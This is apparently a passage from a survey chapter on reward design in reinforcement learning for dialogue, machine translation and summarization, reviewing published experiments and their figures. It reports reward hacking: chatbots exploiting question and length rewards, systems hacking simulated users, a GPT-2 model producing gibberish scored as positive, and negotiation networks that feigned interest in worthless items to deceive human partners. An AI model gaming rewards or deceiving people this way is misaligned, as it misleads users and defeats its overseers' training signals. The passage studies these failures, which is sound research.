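With 100 replies per dataset, a correlation below about 0.2 could easily be due to chance, so no metric correlated reliably with the ratings on Ubuntu. The raters agreed closely with one another, so vague ratings cannot explain this result.

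Even the 0.36 for BLEU-2 depended partly on punctuation and common words such as "the", which carry little meaning. When Liu and colleagues removed them, it fell to 0.20. BLEU-4 would be an especially poor reward here because only four replies scored above one billionth, and the differences among the rest came from the smoothing constant.

Word vectors are lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar contexts. Metrics based on them can give credit for synonyms, but they also introduce other errors. In one Twitter conversation, a person had "never felt more sad", and the proposed reply was "i'm just so happy for you". The vector metrics scored this reply highly, perhaps because the vector for "happy" is close to that of "welcome", which was in the reference.

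The study used one reference reply per conversation. More references might have raised the correlations, but a few extra would still miss most good replies.

### Two copies of a chatbot in conversation

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) used a reward that didn't rely on reference responses. They wanted to fix two faults of chatbots trained with cross-entropy. These chatbots often answer "I don't know", which is common in the training data and fits almost any message. They also get stuck in loops. When two copies of one system talked to each other, they kept repeating "See you later."

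The training had three stages:

1. A network learned to predict replies from about 80 million pairs of messages and replies in film subtitles.
2. Reinforcement learning trained it on single replies, with a reward for fitting the previous message. The schedule resembled that of MIXER.
3. Two copies of the network talked to each other, for two turns at first and later for up to five. REINFORCE then trained the network on the rewards collected over the conversation.

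The reward in the third stage has three parts. Let a be the new reply, q the other speaker's last message, and b the replying speaker's previous turn.

**Ease of answering** is high when the reply is unlikely to receive a dull answer. Li and colleagues listed eight dull answers, such as "I have no idea", and averaged over them:

r₁ = −(1/8) Σₛ (1/length of s) log P(s | a)

where s stands for a dull answer and P is the probability under the network from the first stage. If the dull answers have a typical probability of 0.1 per word, r₁ is 2.3. At 0.01 per word, it is 4.6.

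**New information** is high when a speaker's turn differs from that speaker's previous one:

r₂ = −log cos(h(b), h(a))

where h is the vector that the network computes for a turn. A cosine similarity of 0.9 gives a reward of 0.11, and a similarity of 0.1 gives 2.3.

**Coherence** is high when the reply is probable given the conversation, and the message is probable given the reply:

r₃ = (1/length of a) log P(a | b, q) + (1/length of q) log P_back(q | a)

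where P_back comes from a second network, which learned to predict messages from replies. The total reward is

r = 0.25 r₁ + 0.25 r₂ + 0.5 r₃

A bad reply can score well on each part:

- **Ease of answering** requires only that eight particular sentences become improbable. A question on any subject can achieve that, and so can a goodbye. The trained network did tend to end its replies with a question. To "What's your full name?" it answered "What's yours?"
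- **New information** rewards any change of subject. Since −log cos grows without limit as the similarity approaches zero, an irrelevant remark can earn more than a relevant one. The formula also compares only consecutive turns by the same speaker, so it does not penalize longer loops. In one simulated conversation, both speakers cycled through "How old are you?", "Twelve. What's your name?" and "Daniel."
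- **Coherence** favours bland replies in its first half, because they are probable after almost anything. The second half can favour replies that echo the message. An earlier system that chose its replies by this kind of measure answered "I'm 16" with "16?"

The parts of the reward partly limit one another. An irrelevant reply scores lower on coherence, and one that echoes the previous turn may score low on ease of answering. The outcome depends on how the parts are weighted. Li and colleagues found that the model sometimes moved to a less relevant topic, which they described as a trade-off between relevance and repetition.

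Three judges compared each pair of outputs from the final network and the network from the second stage:

| Question | Final network better | Second-stage network better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of a single reply | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| Ease of answering a single reply | 52% | 23% | 25% |
| Quality of a five-turn simulated conversation | 72% | 12% | 16% |

The reward clearly made replies easier to answer, as r₁ was meant to, but single replies were hardly better overall. The best evidence for the method is that judges strongly preferred its whole conversations. However, those conversations were between two copies of the same network, so the result does not show how the network would do with a person.

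In the automatic test, simulated conversations lasted 4.48 turns on average, up from 3.40 before the third stage. This is weaker evidence because a conversation counted as over when a speaker used one of eight dull phrases or nearly repeated itself, and the reward had trained the network to avoid much the same things. Li and colleagues concluded that no handwritten reward could cover everything that matters in a conversation, and that rewards should ideally come from people.

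### Simulated users and rewards for success

Success is easier to define when a system has a task, such as booking a table. But reinforcement learning needs thousands of conversations, which are expensive to hold with people, so researchers wrote programs to simulate users.

Simulated users are usually agenda-based programs. Each starts with a goal, such as finding a moderately priced Italian restaurant in the east of the city, booking a table for five on Monday at 12:15, and getting the reference number. The program keeps the unfinished steps of this goal in a stack. After each message from the dialogue agent, handwritten rules, some partly random, select the next step, such as stating the type of food or asking for another option. A separate component turns the step into a sentence.

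Dhingra, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Towards End-to-End Reinforcement Learning of Dialogue Agents for Information Access*, used such a simulator to train KB-InfoBot, which helps a user find a film in a database. At each turn the system either asks about one of six attributes, such as the director, or ends the conversation with a list of five films. The reward has these parts:

- If the user's film is on the list, the system earns 2 × (1 − (rank − 1)/5), which is 2 for first place and 0.4 for fifth.
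- If the film is not on the list, or the conversation exceeds ten turns, the system loses 1.
- Every turn costs 0.1.

A system that ranks the film first after three turns receives a reward of 2 − 0.3 = 1.7. Moving the film up one place adds 0.4 and each turn subtracts 0.1, so asking another question is worthwhile if it improves the rank by more than a quarter of a place on average. The designers can make the system more thorough or more hasty by changing these numbers.

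Dhingra and colleagues compared a system that learned only which question to ask with one that also learned to interpret the user's sentences. With a database of 428 films, the first succeeded in 80 percent of simulated conversations and the second in 83 percent. People then held 433 conversations with four versions of the system. The version that learned only which question to ask succeeded in 74 percent of them. The version that learned everything from the simulator had been the best in simulation, but it did worse than the simpler version with people. Dhingra and colleagues blamed the simulator's small vocabulary, since people used words that had not appeared in training.

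### Training with one simulator and testing with others

In *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*, Shi, Qian and colleagues (2019) tested how much the choice of simulator matters. They built six user simulators for a restaurant service. Three followed a handwritten agenda, and three had learned what to do next from human dialogues. Within each group, one simulator worded its messages with templates, one used sentences retrieved from human dialogues, and one used sentences that a network generated.

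They trained one system with each of the six simulators, using a reward of +1 for success, −1 for failure and −0.1 for each additional turn. They then tested every system with all six and with 100 crowd workers, who reported whether the system had solved their problem. A partly solved problem counted as half a success.

| Simulator used in training | Success with that simulator | Average success with all six | Problems solved for people |
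|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda, templates | 97.5% | 82.0% | 81.4% |
| Agenda, retrieved sentences | 90.0% | 93.5% | 90.6% |
| Agenda, generated sentences | 95.0% | 88.2% | 90.4% |
| Learned, templates | 99.0% | 61.6% | 78.1% |
| Learned, retrieved sentences | 93.5% | 57.3% | 82.3% |
| Learned, generated sentences | 77.0% | 46.1% | 60.7% |

Success with the training simulator barely predicted success with people. The system that scored highest with that simulator, at 99 percent, ranked fifth of the six with people. The rank correlation between success with the training simulator and success with people is −0.09, compared with 0.83 when success is averaged over all simulators. Six systems are too few for a precise estimate, and the human results have margins of error of 5 to 7 points, but the difference between the correlations is large.

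The system that scored 99 percent succeeded in only 23 to 36 percent of conversations with the agenda-based simulators. Shi and colleagues traced the problem to gaps in the learned simulators' behavior. These simulators rarely asked whether anything else was on offer, so systems trained with them had little practice with that request.

A simulator that seemed realistic did not necessarily train a good dialogue system. Volunteers who read simulated conversations gave the learned simulator with templates the highest overall rating, 4.74. The simulator that produced the best system was rated only 3.74, but it took its sentences from many different people and had the largest vocabulary of the six simulators.

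### Negotiators that exploited their partner

The failures in the restaurant experiment seem to come from lack of practice. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues found behaviour that exploited a simulated partner's weaknesses. Their networks negotiated in English over how to divide a few books, hats and balls. Each side had its own secret values for the items, adding up to 10 points, and both got nothing if they failed to agree.

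Lewis and colleagues first trained the networks on 5,808 negotiations between people, then used reinforcement learning to reward one network for the points it won against another. When they let both networks learn, the networks' language diverged from human language, an effect now known as language drift. They did not report how far the language diverged. It could drift because the reward counted only points, so two networks adapting to each other could use any words that led to a good deal.

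Lewis and colleagues therefore kept the partner fixed, so it kept responding as it had learned to from human dialogues. After every four reinforcement updates, they gave the learning network one cross-entropy update on human negotiations. They tested the networks with and without a planning step, in which a network simulates how the negotiation might continue after each of ten possible messages and chooses the most profitable message.

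| System | Points against the simulated partner | Points against people | Negotiations with people that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 5.4 | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| Cross-entropy with planning | 7.3 | 5.2 | 72.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with planning | 8.3 | 4.6 | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning raised the average score against the simulated partner by 1.7 points but lowered it against people by 0.4. Lewis and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning outperformed imitation in negotiations with people, but this is true only of negotiations that ended in a deal. In those, the average rose from 6.2 points to 6.4, or to 8.0 with planning. When failed negotiations are counted as zero, both systems trained by reinforcement learning scored slightly lower than plain imitation, which was trained with cross-entropy.

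The trained networks tended to repeat the same demand in different words. The simulated partner often gave in, whereas people walked away, even though this left them with nothing. The networks also opened messages with "Deal" or "I agree" and then made a counter-offer, which people found frustrating. In human negotiations these phrases usually come just before the end, so the networks had probably learned that using them makes acceptance more likely.

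Some networks showed interest in an item that was worthless to them so they could later give it up as a concession. Lewis and colleagues had not programmed this deception. Unlike the repeated demands, it can also work on people, and in one example it won the network all 10 points against a human.

### Laughter and sentiment in logged chats

Real conversations avoid the weaknesses of a simulated user, but a designer still has to decide what to reward in them. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, looked for signs of enjoyment in logged chats. They put over 40 chatbots online and collected 14,232 pairs of a user's message and a bot's reply. Afterwards they computed rewards for:

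- positive sentiment in the user's messages, or a change from negative to positive;
- longer conversations and more words typed by the user;
- laughter, measured by counting each "ha";
- similarity in meaning between the user's message and the bot's reply;
- questions asked by the bot.

A new chatbot then learned from these logs without holding any conversations of its own. It estimated how much future reward each possible next word would bring. These estimates are unreliable for words that rarely follow the preceding text in the logs, and a program that always picks the word with the highest estimate will often pick an overestimated one. Normally the program would try the word, receive less reward than predicted, and correct its estimate, but it cannot do this with fixed logs.

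Trained this way, the chatbot asked a question in every turn and always wrote the maximum of 30 words or punctuation marks. One reply began "where did you get??, that sounds so exciting." The reward for questions was the easiest to exploit because it did not depend on the user's reaction.

Jaques and colleagues prevented this collapse by adding a penalty for departing from the pretrained model. The penalized chatbots wrote plausible sentences and became more cheerful and polite, with remarks such as "i'm so happy that you're not alone". Crowd workers who chatted with them rated their quality between 2.33 and 2.60 on a 7-point scale, compared with 1.87 for the version without the penalty.

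The penalized chatbots drew more of the rewarded reactions from users, but their quality ratings were no better than the pretrained model's. Jaques and colleagues took this to mean that their rewards did not fully capture what makes a good conversation.

Jaques and colleagues also trained a separate chatbot on each reward. Rewarding sentiment gave the highest quality rating, 2.47, followed by questions at 2.29. Laughter gave 1.96 and similarity 1.93. The margins of error were 0.3 to 0.4 points, so most of this ranking is uncertain. Users' upvotes and downvotes gave only 2.14, which the researchers attributed to how seldom people voted.

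### Language models as simulated users

Large language models now simulate the user in much of this work. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes their use in training systems for travel planning, persuasion and asking clarifying questions. Some simulated users are cooperative, while others are deliberately vague or emotional. Their language is far richer than an agenda-based program's, so a small vocabulary is no longer the main problem.

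Simulated users still behave differently from people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models playing the customer in the same 165 customer-service tasks, with the same system serving them. The system succeeded in 63.6 percent of tasks with people and in up to 77.8 percent with simulated customers. As a customer, GPT-4o was polite in 49 percent of its turns and brief in 1 percent, while people were polite in 15.3 percent and brief in 29 percent. Simulated customers also volunteered more information at the start and complained less. More capable models did not consistently behave more like people.

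A reward for task success would also often conflict with what users think of the service. In these tasks, a program determines success by checking whether the database ends up in the expected state. People judged 70.6 percent of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and 33 percent of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of these judgments may be mistaken, because customers cannot see the database.

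Zhou and colleagues studied evaluation and did not train any systems, but *LOGIGEN* (2026) compares two systems trained with simulated users. One simulated user was sampled at a temperature of 0.1, which made it very predictable, and the other at a temperature of 1. The system trained with the predictable user earned higher rewards sooner, but its performance later degraded, while the other system's held up. *LOGIGEN* calls this user-simulator hacking and suggests that the first system had learned phrasings that drew helpful responses from one particular model. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) likewise warns that training can exploit a simulated user that agrees with the system's errors.

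Suh, Raj and colleagues provide the most direct test with people in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026). They trained copies of a small assistant by reinforcement learning, varying only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user. Another was the same model trained further on messages people had written to chatbots. Two other language models graded each conversation to supply the reward. Afterwards, 283 people worked on writing tasks with two assistants side by side and chose the better response at each turn.

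| Assistant's training | Score with role-playing simulator (0–100) | Score with simulator trained on human messages (0–100) | People's preference over the original assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original assistant) | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| With role-playing simulator | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| With simulator trained on human messages | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Training with the role-playing simulator raised the reward by 20 points, but people liked the resulting assistant no more than the original. The two trained assistants were almost indistinguishable in conversations with the role-playing simulator, and the difference showed only in conversations with the other simulator, as in the 2019 restaurant experiment.

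Making the role-playing simulator larger did not significantly improve results on a benchmark built from real conversations. Giving it varied personalities and real opening messages helped, but the simulator trained on human messages was still better, and making that one larger improved it further. The benefit was greatest in open-ended tasks such as creative writing, and there was no significant difference in mathematics or programming.

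Training a simulator on human messages does not always work. In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, four models specialized in imitating people or users behaved less like real customers than most general models did. Zhou and colleagues thought the specialized models were too weak at following the detailed instructions for each task. Suh and colleagues gave their simulator only a general goal for each conversation, which may have suited it better.

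*MIMESIS* (2026) combines several of these remedies in a simulator trained on human conversations and 13 patterns of user behaviour. In eight environments, systems trained with this simulator did better than systems trained with GPT-5.5, a much more general model, when nine unfamiliar models played the user. Testing with unfamiliar simulators gives a better indication of how a system would do with people than testing with the training simulator, but all nine test users were language models.

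## Learning to translate from human ratings

People can also supply the rewards for training a translation system directly. A bilingual reader can rate a translation much faster than a translator can write one, and websites that show machine translations can ask their users for ratings. Researchers first tested this idea with ratings simulated by formulas, and later with real ratings.

### One translation and one score

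They treated the task as bandit learning. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits": a gambler who pulls one arm finds out what it pays, but not what the others would have paid. In translation, each round has four steps:

1. The system receives a sentence.
2. It samples one translation and shows it to the user.
3. The user gives that translation a score.
4. The training program updates the system.

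The program receives a rating for its own translation, but no correct translation and no scores for alternatives. BLEU needs a reference for each sentence, but can then score any number of samples. Minimum risk training scored about 100 translations of every sentence, and no user would rate that many.

Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy (2016), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation*, simulated the user by computing BLEU on references that they hid from the learning program. Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues (2016), in *Stochastic Structured Prediction under Bandit Feedback*, analysed this method further. Its objective is to minimize the expected loss,

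L = E[Δ(y)]

where Δ(y) is the user's loss for translation y, from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst). Their statistical system scores a translation by a weighted sum of its features φ(y), such as the phrases it uses. After each round, the weights w change as follows:

w ← w − γ × Δ(y) × (φ(y) − average φ)

Here γ is the step size, and the average is over all translations the system could produce, weighted by probability. Suppose a sampled translation has a loss of 0.8 and uses once a phrase that occurs 0.3 times per translation on average. The weight of that phrase then falls by 0.8 × (1 − 0.3) × γ, or 0.56γ.

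Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, applied the same objective to a neural network. The resulting update is REINFORCE with a loss in place of a reward. They used negative GLEU as the simulated loss and, in their best version, subtracted the average of all earlier losses as a baseline.

Both groups started with a French-English system trained on European Parliament proceedings and adapted it to news commentary:

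| System and feedback | BLEU before | BLEU after bandit learning | BLEU after training on references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical, one score | 26.5 | 26.7 | 28.3 |
| Statistical, better of two translations | 26.5 | 27.3 | 28.3 |
| Neural, one score | 27.2 | 31.3 | 33.3 |

The neural system gained 4.08 points on news and 5.89 on TED talks. Without the baseline, the gains were 2.89 and 4.18. Learning from comparisons worked best for the statistical system but not for the neural one, where it added at most 1.79 points on news and 0.26 on talks.

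The neural result for news took about 755,000 simulated ratings, nearly 19 for each training sentence. It shows that a single number per translation can be enough to adapt a system, which agrees with Kiegeland and Kreutzer's later finding that informative rewards matter in a new domain. But the ratings came from a formula closely related to BLEU, and the result was measured in BLEU, so the experiment could not show whether people's ratings would work or whether people would prefer the new translations.

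A competition that Amazon and Heidelberg University ran in 2017 also used simulated scores, which an online service returned when teams submitted translations. *A Shared Task on Bandit Learning for Machine Translation* (Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2017) describes the competition.

### Coarse, noisy and skewed ratings

Real ratings are less precise than BLEU scores. Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, imitated three of their imperfections. They started from a smoothed BLEU score s for each sentence and distorted it before the training program received it:

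| Imperfection | Simulated rating | Effect on the improvement in sentence BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse scale | round(g × s) / g | None with six or more levels, then smaller with each level removed |
| Noise | Random, with mean s and variance λ × σ(s)² | None up to about λ = 0.2, about 30% smaller at λ = 1 |
| Skew | s^ρ | At most 10% smaller for most values of ρ, up to 35% smaller at ρ = 4 |

The number g sets how many levels the scale has. With g = 5 there are six levels, and with g = 1 a rating can only be 0 or 1. Even with g = 1, the systems improved by at least a point.

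Nguyen and colleagues modelled the noise on 7,200 sentences that several people had rated from 0 to 100. The raters disagreed most about middling translations, so the standard deviation σ(s) rises to about 33 points at a score of 50 and falls towards zero at either end. Setting λ to 1 reproduces the variance of these human ratings. More noise than that quickly reduced the improvement but did not eliminate it.

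A ρ above 1 in the skew formula represents a harsh rater, and a ρ below 1 represents a lenient one. Lenient ratings did almost no damage. At ρ = 4, a score of 0.3 becomes 0.008, which leaves little difference between the scores of poor and middling translations.

Policy gradient methods can tolerate this kind of noise because it averages out. If the error e has a mean of zero for every translation, then

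E[(s + e) ∇log p(y)] = E[s ∇log p(y)]

so noise makes learning slower but doesn't change its direction. Rounding and skew do change the scores, but they never put a worse translation above a better one. None of the three distortions therefore represents raters who consistently prefer the wrong translation, for instance because it reads smoothly but leaves something out. The experiment shows tolerance of imprecise ratings, not of misleading ones.

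With undistorted ratings, sentence BLEU on the sentences used for bandit learning rose by 2.82 points for German-English and 1.08 for Chinese-English. The systems had already trained on over 95 percent of those sentences with reference translations. On unseen sentences, ordinary BLEU rose by 1.82 and 0.86 points. One more round of cross-entropy training on references instead raised it by 1.48 and 1.18 points, so neither ratings nor references were clearly better here.

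Nguyen and colleagues first tried the actor-critic method of Bahdanau and colleagues, but it did not produce reasonable results because its critic needs references and word-by-word rewards, which bandit learning does not provide. They instead used a critic only to predict a baseline.

### Learning from a log

Companies rarely want a live system to change after every rating, because an untested update could make it worse. They can instead store each sentence with its translation and rating, and train a new system on this log later. This is difficult because the log contains only translations that the old system produced.

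If the old system sampled its translations at random, a standard correction called inverse propensity scoring can estimate how well a new system would have done:

V = average of r × π(y) / μ(y)

where r is the rating, μ(y) is the probability of the translation under the old system, and π(y) is its probability under the new one. A translation with a probability of 0.1 under the old system and 0.3 under the new one counts three times. But commercial systems usually show only their most probable translation. Then μ(y) is always 1, the correction disappears, and the program simply maximizes the average of r × π(y).

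Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation*, proved that this objective has a bad solution. Suppose the log holds translations of two different sentences, one rated 0.9 and the other 0.2. Giving a higher probability to any translation rated above zero raises the average, so the average is highest when the new system gives both a probability of 1, even though the second is poor.

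Dividing by the total probability of the logged translations removes this flaw:

V = (0.9 × π₁ + 0.2 × π₂) / (π₁ + π₂)

Raising π₂ now lowers the result. But V reaches its maximum of 0.9 whenever π₂ is zero, even if π₁ is only 0.001. The program can therefore maximize V by avoiding every translation with less than the top rating, including good ones, and nothing controls which translations replace them. Lawrence and colleagues recommended stopping training early or, better, adding a reward estimator, a model that learns from the log to predict ratings. The estimator can score translations that are not in the log, which gives the program some evidence about where to move the probability.

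Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, tested both remedies on statistical systems, again with BLEU as the simulated rating. For German TED talks, dividing by the total probability added 0.67 BLEU points and the best version with an estimator added 2.02, compared with 2.82 from tuning on references. Logs of randomly sampled translations gave nearly the same gains (0.58 and 2.09), so always showing the best translation did little harm. Lawrence and colleagues suggested that the variety of source sentences makes up for the missing alternatives, since a phrase can receive good ratings in one sentence and bad ones in another.

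### Star ratings and searches on eBay

*Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) was the first paper to try this with real users' feedback. eBay's Spanish site showed machine translations of English product titles and invited users to rate them from one to five stars. The log contained about 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles, half of which had five stars.

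The users' ratings were a poor measure of translation quality. Three bilingual annotators rated 1,000 of the titles again, and their average ratings had a correlation of −0.05 with the users'. Another three annotators judged 2,000 of the users' ratings, and the majority agreed with only 42.3 percent. They mostly accepted high ratings and rejected low ones. For example, users had given the translated title of a packet of bean seeds 1 star, while the annotators gave it 4.66 on average. Users had no instructions, and may have been rating the product, its photograph or their purchase. The task was also hard because many titles are strings of keywords. The annotators who gave stars agreed with one another only slightly better than chance (0.12 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

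Kreutzer and colleagues trained a neural system on this log in several ways:

| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None (starting system) | 28.38 |
| Star ratings as reward | 28.19 |
| Star ratings assigned to titles at random | 28.19 |
| Star ratings with a reward estimator | 28.41 |
| All logged translations as references, ratings ignored | 34.47 |
| Only five-star translations as references | 34.35 |
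| Random selection of the same size as references | 34.16 |

Training on real ratings worked no better than training on random ones. The same method gained 1.81 points with simulated ratings of product titles, or 2.73 with an estimator, so the method did not cause the failure. The large gains in the last three rows came from imitating eBay's existing translations, which taught the system the vocabulary of product titles. Selecting only the five-star translations made no significant difference.

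Metric gaming can also occur when the reward comes from a model of human ratings, as the reward estimator shows. Its predictions correlated at only 0.12 with the users' ratings, compared with 0.88 when it learned to predict BLEU. Training with it raised the predicted rating by 1.49 points, from 53.93, while BLEU hardly changed and Translation Edit Rate worsened from 57.58 to 64.25. Kreutzer and colleagues found that the estimator greatly overrated translations with major faults.

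Searches gave more useful feedback. When a shopper types a Spanish query, eBay translates it into English, finds products and translates their titles into Spanish. A click suggests that the shopper wanted the product, and the query shows which Spanish words they use for it. One shopper searched for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock), but the translated title used "cerradura", another word for a lock. Kreutzer and colleagues collected 164,065 clicked titles and rewarded the model for each word in its translation that matched a word in the query.

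On its own, this reward would have taught the system to write only the words of the query, so the researchers combined it with cross-entropy training on the logged translations. The share of query words that appeared in the translated titles rose from 46.0 percent to 68.1 percent, and BLEU reached 34.52. But training on the same translations without the query reward gave 63.2 percent and 34.39, so the reward improved the choice of particular words much more than it improved BLEU. It could also make other words worse. In one title the system learned the shoppers' word for makeup brushes, "brochas", but translated the cosmetic "foundation" as "fundación", the word for a charitable institution.

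### Five-point ratings and pairwise preferences

After the star ratings failed, it was unclear whether more careful ratings would work. For *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) recruited university students fluent in German and English. Sixteen used a five-point scale to rate 800 translations of sentences from TED talks. Fourteen saw the same translations in 400 pairs and chose the better one or indicated no preference. Some items appeared twice to test whether raters judged them the same way both times.

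The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance:

| Ratings | Agreement between raters | Agreement of raters with themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Five-point | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Five-point, standardized | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Pairwise | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Five-point, standardized, 8 most consistent raters | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Pairwise, 5 most consistent raters | 0.39 | 0.73 |

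Standardizing means subtracting each rater's average and dividing by the spread of that rater's scores, so a 3 from a harsh rater counts for more than a 3 from a lenient one. This correction isn't available for pairwise choices. Pairwise choices also don't show whether two similar translations are both good or both bad, and raters found such pairs hard to judge. When giving five-point ratings, raters had trouble weighing different kinds of error against each other.

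A later overview, *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence, 2020), cites the figures 0.51 and 0.39 as evidence against the common assumption that pairwise comparisons are easier to judge. Those figures exclude half of the five-point raters and nine of the 14 pairwise raters. When all raters were included and their ratings were not standardized, agreement was almost the same for both methods. It is safer to conclude that neither method was clearly more reliable, and that a few inconsistent raters can greatly reduce agreement.

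### A reward estimator for translations

Kreutzer and colleagues then used the ratings to train a translation system. Ordinary training uses millions of sentence pairs, and a system trained directly on only 800 rated translations soon overfits. They therefore first trained a reward estimator to predict the ratings. Predicting a rating is easier than translating, and a trained estimator can score any number of new translations without further human ratings.

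For five-point ratings, the estimator minimizes the squared difference between its prediction and the average standardized rating. For pairwise choices, it gives each translation a score r̂ and predicts the probability that people prefer the first:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r̂(y₁) / (exp r̂(y₁) + exp r̂(y₂))

If the reward model gives two translations scores of 1.0 and 0.5, the predicted probability that a rater prefers the first is 0.62. Kreutzer and colleagues took the formula for this probability from Christiano and colleagues' work on games and simulated robots. Researchers later used preference-trained reward models for summaries as well.

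The translation system sampled five translations of each sentence and learned from the estimated rewards. Kreutzer and colleagues lowered the sampling temperature to 0.5 to avoid translations unlike those the estimator had learned from, where its scores would be less reliable. They repeated the experiment with BLEU scores in place of human ratings:

| Reward | BLEU, human ratings | BLEU, simulated ratings |
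|---|---|---|
| None (starting system) | 27.0 | 27.0 |
| The logged ratings themselves | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Estimator trained on pairwise choices | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| Estimator trained on five-point ratings | 28.1 | 28.2 |

Human ratings worked almost as well as simulated ones, and the estimator gave more than twice the gain of using five-point ratings directly. The shortage of ratings seems to have limited results more than their noise did, since a system that received a GLEU score for every sample reached 32.5.

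The human ratings may not account for all of the improvement, however. To prevent overfitting, Kreutzer and colleagues also trained the estimators on 90,000 translations from other domains, using BLEU scores as ratings. About four fifths of the training batches came from these translations. The main comparison includes no estimator trained on BLEU scores alone, so it does not show how much the 800 human-rated translations added.

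The effect of rater consistency on the final system is also uncertain. Keeping only the eight most consistent raters nearly doubled agreement, but the strength of the estimator's rank correlation with Translation Edit Rate rose only from 0.22 to 0.23, and BLEU stayed at 28.1.

Kreutzer and colleagues judged the new system by BLEU and two other metrics that compare translations with references. The eBay study used BLEU, Translation Edit Rate and the query matches that had served as its reward. People did not rate the trained systems' translations in either study, so the results show that human ratings could bring a system's translations closer to the references, but not that readers preferred them.

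## Replacing ROUGE with a learned model of human judgment

In three studies from 2019 and 2020, researchers trained summarizers on learned rewards and, unlike Kreutzer and colleagues, asked people to judge the results. In two, people preferred these summaries to those from summarizers trained to optimize ROUGE. In the third, the summarizer mostly copied sentences from the article because the people who supplied its training data had rewarded copying.

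### ROUGE scores of individual summaries

Reinforcement learning on ROUGE uses the scores of individual summaries, so ROUGE needs to separate good summaries of an article from poor ones. Böhm, Gao and colleagues tested this in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, using existing crowd ratings of 2,500 summaries, five for each of 500 CNN/Daily Mail articles. They counted a summary as good if its average rating was at least 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1 and was among the two best for its article.

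| Score | Rank correlation with ratings | Share of its choices that were good | Share of good summaries it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.29 | 39% | 43% |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.26 | 41% | 44% |
| ROUGE-L | 0.27 | 39% | 43% |
| BLEU-4 | 0.31 | 41% | 45% |
| Learned reward | 0.51 | 56% | 61% |

More than half of the summaries that ROUGE rated as good were not good. Lin reported correlations of up to 0.99, but for averages over many summaries, which hide these errors. Scialom and colleagues found even weaker correlations in the ratings from Paulus and colleagues.

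The learned reward in the table takes the article and the summary as input and needs no reference summary. BERT, a language model pretrained on large amounts of text, turns both into vectors, and a small network trained on the ratings turns the vectors into a score. The table's figures come from ratings not used in training.

Böhm and colleagues then put this reward into Chen and Bansal's system, which uses reinforcement learning only to choose sentences. Three people rated summaries of 20 articles on a scale from 1 to 3. The average rating was 2.20 with the learned reward and 1.75 with ROUGE as the reward, although the learned reward gave a lower ROUGE-L score (37.5 versus 38.5). The summary produced with the learned reward got the higher rating for 75 percent of the articles, and the one produced with ROUGE did for 15 percent.

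The human ratings may not account for the whole difference. The new system also rewarded each sentence for how much it changed the score of the whole summary, a method Bae and colleagues used to discourage repetition. The test was easy for a learned reward because reinforcement learning had no control over the wording.

### The pairwise loss

Böhm and colleagues trained their reward in two ways: to predict the ratings themselves, or to predict which of two summaries people had rated higher. Predicting the better summary gave a slightly higher correlation with the ratings (0.51 against 0.49). The loss for one pair is

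loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(other))

where r is the reward model's score and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). The σ term is the same preference probability as in the reward estimators for translation, a formula called the Bradley-Terry model (1952) that is now standard in RLHF.

Suppose the reward model gives summary A a score of 1.2 and summary B a score of 0.2. It then predicts a σ(1.2 − 0.2) = 0.73 probability that people prefer A. If they do, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31, and gradient descent pushes the scores further apart with a strength of 1 − 0.73 = 0.27. If they prefer B, the loss is −ln 0.27 = 1.31, and gradient descent pushes the scores in the opposite direction with a strength of 0.73, so a wrong prediction causes a larger correction.

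The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score would leave it unchanged. A reward model's score therefore has no meaning until researchers choose a zero point.

### The KL penalty

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used reinforcement learning to train how a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 chose every word. Labellers picked the best of four texts, which saved reading time. The reward model gave each text a score r, and its loss was the negative logarithm of the ratio of e^r for the chosen text to the sum of e^r for all four.

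In a preliminary experiment, the model continued passages from books, and its reward was the score from a program trained to recognize positive product reviews. After unrestricted training, the model continued unrelated passages with the same gibberish, including "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The program gave such text a 99.97 percent probability of being positive.

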